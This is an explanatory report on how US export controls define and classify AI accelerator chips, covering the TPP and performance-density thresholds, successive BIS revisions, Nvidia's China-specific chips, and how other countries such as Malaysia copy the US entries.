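# How countries decide which AI chips to put on strategic item lists, and how their criteria follow US thresholds

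## Control lists and the measurement of an AI chip's performance

Export controls are laws that govern which goods may leave a country, to which buyers and on what terms. They are built around a strategic item list, or control list, which is a legal list of military goods and dual-use items. Dual-use items are goods, software and technology with both civilian and military or weapons uses, such as microwave amplifiers, high-energy capacitors and encryption equipment. Exporting a listed item requires a permit, and many countries also require one for items that only cross their territory (transit) or change ships in their ports (transshipment).

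In October 2022 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added AI accelerators, the specialized chips used to train and run AI models, to the Commerce Control List under the code 3A090. BIS, the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces the export rules, has revised that entry several times since. Other governments then had to decide whether their own lists needed a similar entry and whose thresholds to use. Countries whose firms trade in US-designed chips face these questions again with each US revision.

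### Four decisions behind one permit

Calling a chip "banned" or "allowed" conflates four decisions that governments make separately, often in different parts of their regulations: whether to list the item, which destinations need a license, how to judge license applications, and how to treat unlisted goods.

A control list describes an item, usually by its technical properties, but listing alone does not determine whether a given shipment needs a license. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which corrects the text of 3A090, cites the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the agency's authority for two distinct things, keeping a list and requiring licenses.

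In the corrected text, items on the same list need licenses for different destinations. By February 2025 the entry had three parts. The most powerful chips, in 3A090.a, needed a license to go anywhere in the world, though BIS announced that May that it would not enforce the rule behind this worldwide requirement. Weaker chips, in 3A090.b, needed one only for certain groups of countries of concern, excluding some close US partners. Stand-alone high-bandwidth memory, in 3A090.c, needed one only for Macau and Country Group D:5, the US list of arms-embargoed destinations, which includes China. License requirements can also depend on who owns the buyer. Since November 2023, as the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) recalled in guidance to exporters, the license requirement has applied to buyers in other countries if their ultimate parent company is headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country.

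Whether an exporter gets a required license depends on the license review policy, the standard by which the authority judges applications. In its 2023 revision of the chip rules, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) set a presumption of denial for Macau and the D:5 countries and a presumption of approval for the same chips to most other destinations. This standard can change without a change to the list. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review for some sales to China, including Nvidia's H200. It amended parts 742, 744 and 748 of the export regulations but not part 774, which contains the Commerce Control List, so the H200 stayed on the list and still needed a license.

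Unlisted goods fall under catch-all controls, which require exporters to notify the authorities or get a permit because of the suspected end use or end user. Malaysia, for instance, has such a provision. These controls depend on what the exporter knows, and they can cover even low-end products. When BIS restricted supplies for Chinese supercomputers in 2022, one company or association complained that the rule could block even a standard laptop if someone used it in such a machine. BIS replied that its definition of a supercomputer was clear enough: at least 100 petaflops at 64-bit precision, or 200 at 32-bit, within 41,600 cubic feet.

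Separating the technical parameters from the destinations and review policy is useful to countries that follow US controls. A foreign entry copied from 3A090 goes out of date if BIS changes the technical parameters, but it still describes the right chips if BIS changes only the destinations or the review policy. In the second case, the other government can keep its own list of destinations and its own standard for approval. While a government amends an outdated entry, a catch-all control can cover the gap, but exporters then have to work out which chips officials have in mind.

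### Where the entries come from

Many dual-use entries began in one of the multilateral regimes, groups of states that agree on common control lists. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which argues that governments should treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium, describes two of them. The Nuclear Suppliers Group coordinates controls on nuclear materials, and the Australia Group harmonizes controls that keep chemical and biological weapons from spreading. The Missile Technology Control Regime does similar work for missiles. The Wassenaar Arrangement covers chips as part of its controls on conventional arms and dual-use goods, which include electronics and computers.

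The World Trade Organization counts 42 states in the Wassenaar Arrangement and describes their decisions as consensual and politically binding. A single member can therefore hold up a new entry, and an agreed entry has no legal force in a state until that state writes it into its own law. The Arrangement's founding document also leaves each state alone to decide whether to allow or refuse a particular transfer. Members therefore share a control list and report certain transfers and refusals to one another, but they have no common list of destinations or common review policy.

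The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540 (2004)*, adopted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, legally binds every UN member, including those outside the regimes. It aims to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and their means of delivery from spreading, above all to non-state actors such as terrorist groups. The Council decided that all states "shall" establish, review and maintain controls on the export, transit, transshipment and re-export of related materials, together with end-user controls and penalties. The resolution recognizes that control lists are useful, but only "calls upon" states to develop them when necessary.

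The resolution does not mention computer chips, and it does not cover conventional military modernization, which is a large part of the US case against selling them to China. A country whose list has no AI chip entry is therefore not in breach for that reason alone. The link is indirect, through the Council's definition of "related materials", which includes items on national control lists that could be used to design weapons of mass destruction. BIS has justified its chip controls partly by the use of advanced computing in designing such weapons, and a government that listed accelerators on that ground could fairly argue that its duties under the resolution now extended to them.

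A state can also add entries on its own, as the United States did with 3A090. BIS gives "regional stability" as the main reason for the control. When a member of Congress raised industry's worries, BIS replied that it shared the concern about unilateral controls that put US companies at a disadvantage. Other states adopt an existing list. MITI Malaysia's *Regulatory Updates* (2025), a presentation by the ministry that administers the country's Strategic Trade Act 2010, gives the European Union's list as the basis of Malaysia's own and Resolution 1540 as the international obligation behind the act. This saves a great deal of technical work, but a chip that is missing from the European list will also be missing from Malaysia's unless Malaysia adds it. The lists' common origin also explains why codes look alike across countries. Category 3 is electronics in both the US and Malaysian lists, and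 Malaysia's code for the chips in 3A090 is 3U090.

### How a US rule reaches a firm abroad

Under the Export Administration Regulations, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) treats all US-origin items as subject to its rules "wherever located". Foreign-made goods can also be subject to them. BIS's plain-language guidance lists three ways this happens: the product contains more than a set percentage of controlled US content, it derives directly from certain US technology or software, or it comes from a plant that is itself the product of such technology. The last two, known as the foreign direct product rules, are important for accelerators because US companies design many of the leading chips and have them made in Asia. Shipping an item subject to the regulations from one foreign country to another is a re-export, which needs a license only if a specific license requirement applies.

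If a distributor in Kuala Lumpur sells US-designed accelerators that meet the 3A090 parameters to a customer in Shanghai, US law requires the distributor to hold a license from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), although neither party is in the United States. The US rule does not oblige the Malaysian government to list the chip, inspect the cargo or stop the ship. If no Malaysian law covers the sale, the shipment can be lawful in Malaysia and still violate US law. BIS can pursue a case against the distributor or put it on the Entity List, after which other companies need a license to supply it with goods under US jurisdiction. BIS regulations direct the bureau's officials in Malaysia to act consistently with Malaysian law as far as possible.

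A government may want its own control-list entry even though US law already binds its firms. Without one, its customs officers have no domestic legal basis in the list for holding a shipment, and a foreign agency makes the decisions about its traders.

### Total processing performance

An entry for AI chips needs a way to tell advanced chips from ordinary ones. The October 2022 version multiplied bit length by TOPS, trillions of operations per second. Commenters objected that the rule did not define an "operation" and that the industry had no consistent definition either. BIS agreed. It considered issuing a practitioner's guide, then decided with its technical advisory committee to rewrite the formula instead. The 2023 rule introduced total processing performance (TPP), and the February 2025 text keeps the definition:

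TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation, summed over all processing units on the chip.

*MacTOPS* is the peak number of multiply-accumulate computations a chip can perform per second, in trillions. Each computation multiplies two numbers and adds a third (D = A × B + C). Matrix multiplication consists of many of these steps, and most of the computation in AI models is matrix multiplication.

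*The factor of 2* reflects chipmakers' habit of counting the multiplication and the addition as separate operations on their datasheets. The product 2 × MacTOPS therefore usually equals the TOPS or FLOPS figure (operations, or floating-point operations, per second) on the datasheet, so doubling that figure would apply the factor twice.

*Bit length* is the size of the numbers in bits, and if the two inputs to the multiplication differ in length, the longer one counts. Chips work faster on shorter numbers, so a raw count of operations would overstate the performance of a chip that runs at low precision. Multiplying by bit length puts the counts on one scale. In BIS's example, 600 trillion integer operations per second at 8 bits and 300 teraFLOPS at 16 bits both give a TPP of 4,800.

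Three further rules determine which speed goes into the formula. The speed must be the theoretical maximum, which BIS takes to be the highest value the manufacturer claims in its manual or brochure. If a chip runs at several precisions, the one with the highest TPP counts. The speed must also be for dense matrices, which excludes the much higher speeds some chips reach on sparse matrices by skipping zeros. Nvidia's chips can do this only when at least two of every four consecutive values are zero.

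A hypothetical chip reaches 200 teraFLOPS at 16 bits on dense matrices. Half of that is 100 MacTOPS, and 2 × 100 × 16 = 3,200. The same calculation gives 2,800 for its 350 TOPS at 8 bits and 1,600 for its 50 teraFLOPS at 32 bits. Its TPP is the highest of the three, 3,200. If the brochure advertises 400 teraFLOPS "with sparsity", the resulting figure of 6,400 has no legal effect.

### Performance density

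Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's "applicable die area" in square millimeters. A die is a single piece of processed silicon, and one packaged chip may hold several. The applicable area excludes memory dies. It includes only logic dies made with non-planar transistors, which rise above the silicon surface, unlike the flat transistors of older processes.

The invented chip could come in three versions with the same computing speed and different amounts of counted silicon.

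| Counted die area | Calculation | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 500 mm² | 3,200 ÷ 500 | 6.4 |
| 1,000 mm² | 3,200 ÷ 1,000 | 3.2 |
| 2,100 mm² | 3,200 ÷ 2,100 | about 1.5 |

Only dies made on a non-planar process count toward the area. If half of the 1,000 square millimeters came from a planar process, the area counted would be 500 and the density would be 6.4. A manufacturer therefore cannot lower the density by packaging cheap, older dies with the processor.

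BIS added density in 2023 because buyers could get around a limit on TPP alone by using a larger number of smaller chips to reach the same total. Splitting a chip does not lower its density. If the 500 square millimeter version were split in two, each half would have a TPP of 1,600 on 250 square millimeters, so the density would still be 6.4. To lower it, the designer has to spread the computing over a larger area of advanced silicon, which makes each unit of performance more expensive.

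### Why regulators use numbers, and what the numbers miss

A performance parameter covers a new chip as soon as it appears, whoever makes it. A list of product names would be easier to read, but it would go out of date with the next product launch, and manufacturers could avoid it by renaming their chips. The US entry, 3A090, covers graphics processors, tensor processors, application-specific chips and several other types. Exporters can classify a chip from its datasheet, and another country can adopt the same threshold without naming any company. 3A090 is not purely numerical, though, because for chips below a certain TPP it also depends on whether the maker designs or markets them for datacenters.

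Numerical thresholds have weaknesses too. A factory that makes chips to another firm's design may not know their performance figures. The 2025 rules therefore presume that certain advanced chips belong in 3A090.a unless, for example, an approved designer vouches for their figures or the transistor count is low enough. Manufacturers can also design chips to fall just below a threshold. Fixed thresholds also become outdated quickly. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) found in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* that 16-bit performance doubled every 1.43 years. At that rate, a threshold set at the performance of today's best chip would be about a quarter of the best chip's performance three years later. BIS accepts that its parameters may need re-evaluation over time, and governments that copy them take on the same task.

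Peak performance is also a poor guide to how useful a chip is, and two chips with equal TPP can differ greatly in practice. Software accounts for part of the difference. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that AMD's best datacenter chip of 2025 had 1.12 times the 16-bit peak performance of Nvidia's, yet they did not expect buyers to switch in large numbers, partly because Nvidia's CUDA software is more efficient and more widely supported.

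TPP also has no term for interconnect, the links over which chips exchange data when thousands of them train one model. Nvidia's A800 and H800, which it made for China after the 2022 rule, were nearly the same as its restricted chips but had slower links. It is uncertain how much these slower links hold a developer back. The Chinese company DeepSeek reportedly trained a model on a few thousand H800s and made up for much of the lost bandwidth with better software.

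Memory is probably the most serious omission. A processor that is waiting for data does not reach its peak speed, and the capacity and bandwidth of the memory beside Nvidia's processors have doubled only about every 3.3 to 3.4 years, less than half the pace of 16-bit computing performance. The memory provision in 3A090 covers stand-alone high-bandwidth memory but excludes memory packaged with a processor, so it does not address this omission. In its January 2026 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added ceilings on total memory bandwidth and TPP, but only to decide which chips qualify for case-by-case review. A country that copies only the TPP and density thresholds can identify the same listed chips as BIS, but its own law has no figures for deciding which of those chips qualify for such a review.

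## The US entry for AI chips, 2022 to 2025

BIS wrote 3A090 in October 2022, replaced the text a year later, and added to the new text in December 2024 and January 2025. The performance thresholds in the 2023 version stayed the same through the end of 2025, but the set of chips that needed a US license changed because BIS also used presumptions about who had designed a chip and letters to individual companies. The technical parameters that other governments copy include only part of these US controls.

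### The October 2022 test

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) created an entry that covered a chip only if it met two conditions. The chip had to be able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, counting all inputs and outputs in both directions except traffic to volatile memory (working memory that loses its contents without power). It also had to reach a processing performance of 4,800, which the bureau then calculated as bit length times TOPS. The transfer-rate condition included chips that could be programmed to reach that rate, so a maker could not avoid it with a setting that the customer could reverse.

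BIS drew the performance condition broadly to cover ordinary digital processors, other digital computing units, analog units (whose TOPS exporters multiplied by eight) and any combination of these that added up to 4,800. A technical note named artificial neurons, optical units and memristors, which store a value as electrical resistance. This breadth guarded against unconventional designs but made the calculation uncertain. A unit with N inputs counted as performing 2N − 1 operations each time it updated its output. Read literally, that counts a multiply-accumulate step with three inputs as five operations, rather than the two listed on a datasheet. The bit length was that of the longest input or output. Many AI chips multiply 8-bit numbers but keep the running total in 32 bits, so exporters could be unsure whether to multiply by 8 or 32, although BIS's own example used 8. BIS settled both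 points in its 2023 formula by fixing the factor at 2 and taking the bit length only from the inputs to the multiplication.

BIS justified the control by citing China's announced goal of leading the world in AI by 2030 and its rapid development of exascale supercomputers, which perform at least a billion billion calculations per second. BIS said China was using such systems to speed up military decisions, planning and logistics, and in autonomous systems for electronic warfare, radar and jamming. BIS also cited the design of nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, and the surveillance of Chinese citizens.

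BIS set a performance threshold instead of relying on end-use controls alone, which generally apply when an exporter knows that a shipment will serve a weapons program. It argued in its 2023 rule that China's policy of military-civil fusion, which removes barriers between civilian industry and the armed forces, had made it much harder for exporters and officials to identify purely civil sales. A performance threshold avoids the need to know the buyer's purpose. Any government choosing between a list entry and its catch-all control can use the same argument.

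The 2022 license requirement applied only to China, apart from anti-terrorism requirements for Iran, Syria and North Korea. BIS reviewed applications for the chips under a presumption of denial. It described the control as unilateral and promised to replace it if a multilateral regime adopted one. A commenter later asked BIS to move the entry to the 900 series because the control was unilateral. BIS refused because it planned to submit the item to the Wassenaar Arrangement. The code 3A090 therefore looks like that of a multilateral entry, and a foreign official cannot tell from it that no regime had agreed to the control.

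### The A800 and H800

Nvidia's A100, its leading datacenter chip of 2020, reaches 312 teraFLOPS at 16 bits on dense matrices, which gives a performance of 4,992. Its links to other chips carry 600 gigabytes per second. Both figures are at or just above the 2022 thresholds, which suggests that BIS based them on this chip. Its successor, the H100, exceeded both thresholds by a wide margin.

Nvidia then sold Chinese customers two modified versions, the A800 and the H800. It cut the link speed from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second on the A800 and from 900 to 400 on the H800. The connection to the host computer adds about 64 gigabytes per second on the A800 and 128 on the H800, so both stayed under 600. The cuts did not affect processing performance. The H800 kept the H100's performance of about 15,800, more than three times the threshold, but fell outside the entry because the entry covered only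 chips that met both conditions. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, describes the design of such chips as legal.

The 2022 test covered only chips that met both of its conditions, so a designer could stay below either threshold and exceed the other by any amount. Any country that had copied the 2022 text would have had the same gap in its own law.

### The October 2023 text

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded that some chips below its thresholds could train AI models nearly as well as the restricted ones. In a summary of the new rule, it said it had removed "interconnect bandwidth" as a parameter, citing public comments, recent technology and its analysis of the first rule's effect on national security. The rule's explanation is inconsistent on this point, because BIS also told a commenter who wanted the transfer rate defined that it was keeping the parameter.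 The revised entry contains no such test, so an official who copies a US control has to work from the amended entry and not from the explanation printed before it.

The rewritten entry, which took effect on November 17, 2023, changed how the conditions combine, so that a chip falls under 3A090 if it meets the conditions in any one row of this table.

| Paragraph | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
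| a.1 | 4,800 or more | any |
| a.2 | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| b.1 | 2,400 or more, under 4,800 | 1.6 or more, under 5.92 |
| b.2 | 1,600 or more | 3.2 or more, under 5.92 |

Paragraph a.1 keeps the old performance threshold but drops the transfer-rate condition, which was enough to cover the A800 and H800. Paragraph a.2 extends the strictest treatment to smaller chips. A chip with a TPP of exactly 4,800 on about 811 square millimeters of advanced silicon has a density of 5.92, so a.2 roughly covers pieces of such a chip that are at least a third of its size.

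The density thresholds effectively set a minimum silicon area for chips that stay outside the entry. A chip with a TPP of 3,200 stays outside paragraph b only if its density is under 1.6, which takes more than 2,000 square millimeters. The lithography machines that print advanced chips expose at most about 858 square millimeters at a time, so the designer would need at least three large dies. At a TPP of 2,400, the minimum is still more than 1,500 square millimeters. Just below that, the density threshold rises to 3.2, so a chip with a TPP of 2,399 needs only about 750 square millimeters, which fits on one die. This gives designers a strong reason to stop just short of 2,400. Chips with a TPP below 1,600 are outside 3A090 whatever their density.

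BIS was most concerned about the chips in paragraph a, but it thought a developer with enough money could still train large AI systems on those in paragraph b. For paragraph b, BIS created a license exception, Notified Advanced Computing, that lets exporters ship listed chips to China without a license. The exporter must have a written purchase order and notify BIS before the first shipment. BIS and the other export control agencies review the notice within 25 calendar days, and the exporter may ship if they do not object. The exception does not cover military buyers.

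The entry also leaves out chips that the maker does not design or market for datacenters, provided their TPP is under 4,800. BIS wanted to keep the new, lower thresholds from covering more and more consumer products as ordinary chips improved. A consumer chip at or above 4,800 stays on the list but is eligible for the notification procedure. A government that copied the thresholds without this exclusion would list gaming chips that BIS does not.

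### Sorting chips under both texts

The table below applies the 2022 and 2023 texts to the hypothetical chip with a TPP of 3,200, in its three sizes, and to five Nvidia chips. The Nvidia figures come from the company's published specifications for dense matrices and from the size of the processor die. Every chip is assumed to be marketed for datacenters.

| Chip | Link speed (GB/s) | TPP | Counted area (mm²) | Density | October 2022 text | October 2023 text |
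|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical, small | any | 3,200 | 500 | 6.4 | outside | a.2 |
| Hypothetical, medium | any | 3,200 | 1,000 | 3.2 | outside | b.1 and b.2 |
| Hypothetical, large | any | 3,200 | 2,100 | about 1.5 | outside | outside |
| A100 | 600 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 | covered | a.1 and a.2 |
| H100 | 900 | about 15,800 | 814 | 19.4 | covered | a.1 and a.2 |
| A800 | 400 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 | outside | a.1 and a.2 |
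| H800 | 400 | about 15,800 | 814 | 19.4 | outside | a.1 and a.2 |
| H20 | 900 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 | outside | outside |

The hypothetical chip's TPP is under 4,800, so the 2022 text does not cover it at any size or link speed. Under the 2023 text, each of its three versions has a different status, although all three compute at the same speed. None of them would be covered if the maker sold them only for gaming computers.

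### What commenters asked for

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) received 43 responsive comments on the 2022 rules and sorted them into 78 topics without naming the commenters. Some comments asked for a clearer performance formula, which BIS provided by defining total processing performance (TPP). The other comments that matter most to a country copying the entry concern products that contain a listed chip or are classified under another code.

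Companies usually ship listed chips inside servers or on circuit boards. The companion entry 4A090 covers computers and components that contain even one chip above the 3A090 limits. A commenter called this too broad for civilian products and asked BIS to exempt computers with a single such chip if nobody had installed it to evade the rule. BIS refused, because companies could then move chips across borders by building them into larger products. It confirmed that 4A090 covers general-purpose computers but not, for example, network routers or DNA sequencing machines.

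A second problem was overlapping codes. Many chips and computers with encryption functions have their own entries, and in 2022 BIS had extended the license requirement to items in any other entry that matched the performance of 3A090. Several commenters said their compliance systems could not handle this because they were built to give each product one code. BIS agreed and added a paragraph ending in ".z" to each of the nine entries where it found an overlap, such as 5A002.z for encryption hardware. To match US coverage, another government needs equivalents of 3A090, 4A090 and the .z paragraphs. Otherwise, a trader could correctly classify a powerful accelerator under an encryption code that has no AI chip control.

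### High-bandwidth memory, December 2024

AI accelerators depend on high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit next to the processor and feed it data. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls* (2024) added this memory to 3A090 as paragraph c, with compliance required from December 31, 2024. BIS said that advanced AI models and supercomputers need the memory's capacity and bandwidth. It warned that such models could support military and intelligence work, powerful cyberattacks and mass surveillance, and could make it easier for non-experts to develop weapons of mass destruction.

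The control applies to memory with a "memory bandwidth density" above 2. This density is the memory's bandwidth in gigabytes per second divided by the area of its package or stack in square millimeters. For example, a stack that delivers 400 gigabytes per second from 100 square millimeters has a density of 4 and needs a license for export to China. The control applies whether or not the memory follows the industry's published standards.

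Paragraph c excludes memory packaged with a processor, so it affects Chinese companies that want to buy memory for their own accelerators but not those that buy finished accelerators.

The same rule also changed how BIS defined advanced memory chips. The old definition relied partly on the spacing of a chip's features, with a limit of 18 nanometers. This was a poor measure because manufacturers could raise memory density considerably without shrinking that spacing, by using more compact cells or stacking memory in layers. The definition also missed high-bandwidth memory entirely. BIS replaced it with limits on the area of each memory cell and on memory per square millimeter.

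### The foundry presumption, January 2025

In 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) told foundries, which make chips to other companies' designs, to treat more than 50 billion transistors combined with high-bandwidth memory as a "red flag" that a chip probably needed a license. By January 2025, BIS had found that chips with fewer transistors could also meet the 3A090 thresholds, and that some customers were trying to get them by misstating what they had ordered. A contract may bar the foundry from examining the design file, and performance is hard to judge from the file. A customer can also order a modest die and have another company package it into something more powerful.

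BIS responded by reversing the burden of proof. When a foundry or a packaging company exports a logic chip made on an advanced process (roughly the 16/14 nanometer generation or newer, or with non-planar transistors), BIS presumes that the chip falls under 3A090.a and that its maker intends it for datacenters. The presumption binds only the foundry and the packaging company, and they can overcome it in three ways:

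- An approved or authorized designer supplies a datasheet or statement showing that the chip is below the 3A090.a thresholds.
- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside Macau and the D:5 countries, and attests that the finished product has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- An approved packaging company attests to the same transistor count.

The foundry can estimate a chip's transistor count by multiplying the die's area by the number of transistors its process can fit on a square millimeter. If the process fits 100 million, a die of 250 square millimeters has at most 25 billion transistors, which is under the limit. Two such dies in one package come to 50 billion, which is over it, so BIS looks at the finished package. This method may overstate the count, so in close cases the foundry may use the design data instead.

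BIS published initial lists of 33 approved designers, including Nvidia, AMD, Apple and Alphabet, and 24 approved packaging and testing companies, including the Malaysian firm KESM Industries. Authorized designers were a transitional group. They had to be headquartered in Taiwan or in certain countries friendly to the United States, have no parent company in Macau or a D:5 country, and agree to have the foundry report on them to BIS every quarter. From April 13, 2026, a designer could stay in this group only with a pending application for approved status, and only for 180 days after applying. BIS changed the foundry rules again in 2026.

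The presumption did not alter the 3A090 thresholds, and a country could copy TPP and density exactly without adopting it. The difference is large for a country with foundries or packaging plants. That country's law might leave a chip unlisted because the customer's datasheet shows a low TPP, while US law treats the same chip as 3A090.a until an approved source vouches for it.

Frequent amendments also produced errors. In the January 2025 version, BIS wrote in one row of the license table that a requirement applied to the whole entry "except 3A090.a" when it meant that the requirement applied to 3A090.a. BIS corrected the row in February, but another government that copied the table before then would have adopted the opposite of the intended rule.

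### The H20

Nvidia designed the H20 for China after the 2023 rewrite. The chip performs 296 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, which gives it a TPP of 2,368, just under the 2,400 threshold. A chip with that TPP needs a die larger than 740 square millimeters to stay under a density of 3.2, and the H20's die is 814. Because BIS had dropped the transfer-rate test, Nvidia could give the H20 the H100's full link speed of 900 gigabytes per second. It also gave the chip about 4 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth, compared with 3.35 for the H100.

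The H20 had about 15 percent of the H100's peak computing performance but better memory. How quickly a trained model answers users often depends on how fast the chip can read from memory, so the H20 was far more useful for that work than one would expect from its TPP.

On April 9, 2025, the US government notified Nvidia that it needed a license to export the H20 to China and the other D:5 countries. Nvidia told investors that the requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. The government cited the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. AMD disclosed a similar requirement for its MI308.

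BIS did this without amending 3A090, under regulations that let it inform a company individually that certain exports need a license because of the risk of a restricted end use. The government had used such notices with Nvidia before. In August 2022, weeks before BIS published the first rule, it told Nvidia that the A100 and H100 needed licenses for China. In October 2023, it made part of the second rule binding on Nvidia before the rule's published effective date. The April 2025 notice went further by restricting a chip that the published thresholds allowed. It used two measures that the entry does not apply to processors, one of which BIS had removed from the entry in 2023.

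The US restriction on the H20 is the hardest kind of change for other governments to follow. A foreign entry identical to 3A090 would not have covered the chip, and the Federal Register contained no new parameter to copy. A government that wanted to match the restriction would have had to use its catch-all control or write its own memory threshold.

Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion for H20 inventory and purchase commitments in the quarter that ended in April 2025. In July the company said the US government had assured it that it would get licenses, and the first were issued in August. President Trump said the United States would take 15 percent of the revenue from the sales. By then Chinese regulators had summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the chip, and they discouraged Chinese companies from buying it. Nvidia reported H20 sales of about $50 million for the quarter that ended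 in October, compared with $4.6 billion in the quarter that ended in April. In December 2025 Trump announced that the United States would allow sales of the more powerful H200. BIS put this into a rule the following month, and the 3A090 thresholds stayed the same throughout.

### How often to revise the thresholds

BIS makes the main case for frequent revision, citing in its 2023 responses the speed of technological change and its experience of enforcing the rules. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had set the underlying policy by rejecting the earlier aim of staying a couple of generations ahead of rivals and calling for as large a lead as possible. One commenter predicted that Chinese developers would explore every viable way to stay at the frontier of AI, and that the pressure to do so would grow as chips made elsewhere improved. In January 2025 the leaders of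 the House select committee on China asked the White House to consider restricting the H20.

The A800 and H800 are the best evidence for this view. Chinese companies could buy them for about a year, and the H800 had the same TPP as the H100. The most direct way to close such a gap is to set a new threshold.

Rising performance, the other usual argument for revision, can support either loosening or tightening the controls. As chips improve, a fixed limit of 4,800 covers more ordinary products each year, which is a reason to raise it. But companies also tend to design chips just below the limit, which is a reason to lower it or add a new parameter. In 2023 BIS addressed both concerns for a time by lowering the limits for datacenter chips without restricting consumer chips under 4,800.

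Most objections to frequent rule changes come from exporters and their associations. A commenter on the 2022 rule said that only a small group of specialists could fully understand it, and that other companies would either break it unknowingly or refuse lawful sales to be safe. Others asked for longer notice before new rules took effect. BIS accepted that notice helps compliance and generally allowed 30 days in 2023, but it argued that six months' notice in 2022 would have let Chinese buyers stockpile equipment. This trade-off explains why the government has sent letters ahead of its rules.

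Commenters also warned of lost sales. They argued that companies reinvest Chinese revenue in research, that foreign and Chinese suppliers would fill the gap, and that manufacturers abroad would design US parts out of their products to escape US jurisdiction. In May 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the controls a failure and said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from about 95 percent to 50 percent. These critics have a commercial interest in the outcome, but Nvidia's $4.5 billion charge shows that a sudden change can be expensive. Most of their objections, though, would apply equally to a strict threshold that never moved.

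The effect on Chinese rivals is harder to judge. BIS conceded that its restrictions might create opportunities for Chinese suppliers, and said that it had targeted items China could not yet make itself. The commenters' warning fits the Chinese government's decision to discourage purchases of the H20, a chip that Chinese companies had been buying in large quantities. But as BIS pointed out in 2024, Chinese leaders had sought a semiconductor industry independent of foreign suppliers for decades, so the controls can explain at most part of that decision.

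The foundry rule partly reduces the uncertainty by scheduling increases in its transistor limit. For chips without high-bandwidth memory, the limit rises from 30 billion to 35 billion for exports in 2027 and to 40 billion from 2029. Companies can plan around a published schedule, and another government can copy it once instead of waiting for each amendment. A schedule can account for steady technical progress but not for a redesign like the H800. BIS has not scheduled changes to the TPP or performance density thresholds.

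## The 2026 US rule on H200-class chips for China

The rule that opened the way for H200 sales to China took effect on January 15, 2026, after President Trump's announcement of December 8, 2025. It changed the license review policy but not 3A090 itself. BIS now reviews some applications to export such chips to China case by case, together with the other reviewing agencies, instead of presuming denial.

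### The two ceilings

An application qualifies for case-by-case review only if the chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its total DRAM bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. DRAM, or dynamic random-access memory, is a processor's working memory, and high-bandwidth memory is one kind of it. The Bureau of Industry and Security defines total DRAM bandwidth as the combined rate at which a chip exchanges data with all its DRAM, inside or outside the chip's package.

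Memory that the chip reaches remotely over an interconnect does not count toward this total if it already counts toward the chip's interconnect bandwidth. Exporters must also report interconnect bandwidth, but BIS set no ceiling for it. In principle, a designer could therefore keep some memory out of the capped total by placing it behind an interconnect, although BIS would see the result in the application.

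This measure applies to a whole processor, like the April 2025 letter on the H20 and unlike the measure for stand-alone memory in 3A090.c. The new test does not use performance density.

### What the exporter must certify

Meeting both ceilings is not enough. Without the following certifications, or a commitment to supply them before export, BIS applies the old presumption of denial. The applicant must:

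- report how many units it has shipped to commercial customers for use in the United States, along with the chip's TPP, memory and interconnect bandwidth, packaged memory capacity and peak power use, and explain any change in specifications since launch;
- show that the exports will not delay any US customer's order for its advanced chips, or divert foundry capacity that would otherwise serve US users;
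- show that the total TPP exported to China and Macau will be at most half of the total shipped to US customers for the same product since its launch;
- confirm that the chips are not for military, military-intelligence or weapons-of-mass-destruction uses, and that no barred party is involved in the sale or will get remote access;
- obtain the buyer's procedures for screening its own customers, and describe the physical security at the buyer's site;
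- list the intended remote users located in, or ultimately owned by companies in, Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela;
- verify, if the buyer rents out computing, that nobody will pass the weights of models trained on the chips to undisclosed users without BIS's permission, or give barred parties remote access to algorithms trained on them;
- have an independent laboratory check every shipment in the United States before export.

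The laboratory must be headquartered in the United States. It cannot have a controlling owner in Macau or a D:5 country, or any financial stake in the sale beyond its fee. It may test a sample of each batch. BIS can disqualify a laboratory at any time and for any reason.

The cap limits a company's shipments of a chip to China to half of its shipments to US customers. A company that has shipped 400,000 units to US customers could send up to 200,000 to China, and the allowance grows with further US sales. In its introduction to the rule, BIS described the cap in terms of shipments, while the regulation counts TPP, but the two give the same result for a single model. The cap also excludes chips designed only for China. The H800 is below the TPP ceiling, but if Nvidia never sold it to US customers, it could not ship any to China under the rule.

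BIS's summary also limits the policy to chips that were on sale in the United States when the rule was published. The regulation sets no such date, so another government working from the summary would copy a condition that is not in the legal text.

### Products or a capability judgment

Nvidia advertises the H200 at 1,979 teraFLOPS at 16 bits, a speed it reaches only on sparse matrices. Its dense speed is half that, 989.5 teraFLOPS, and multiplying by 16 gives a TPP of 15,832. Its memory bandwidth is 4,800 gigabytes per second. Both the TPP and the memory bandwidth are about a quarter below the rule's ceilings. A slower version, the H200 NVL, has the same memory bandwidth and a TPP of 13,368.

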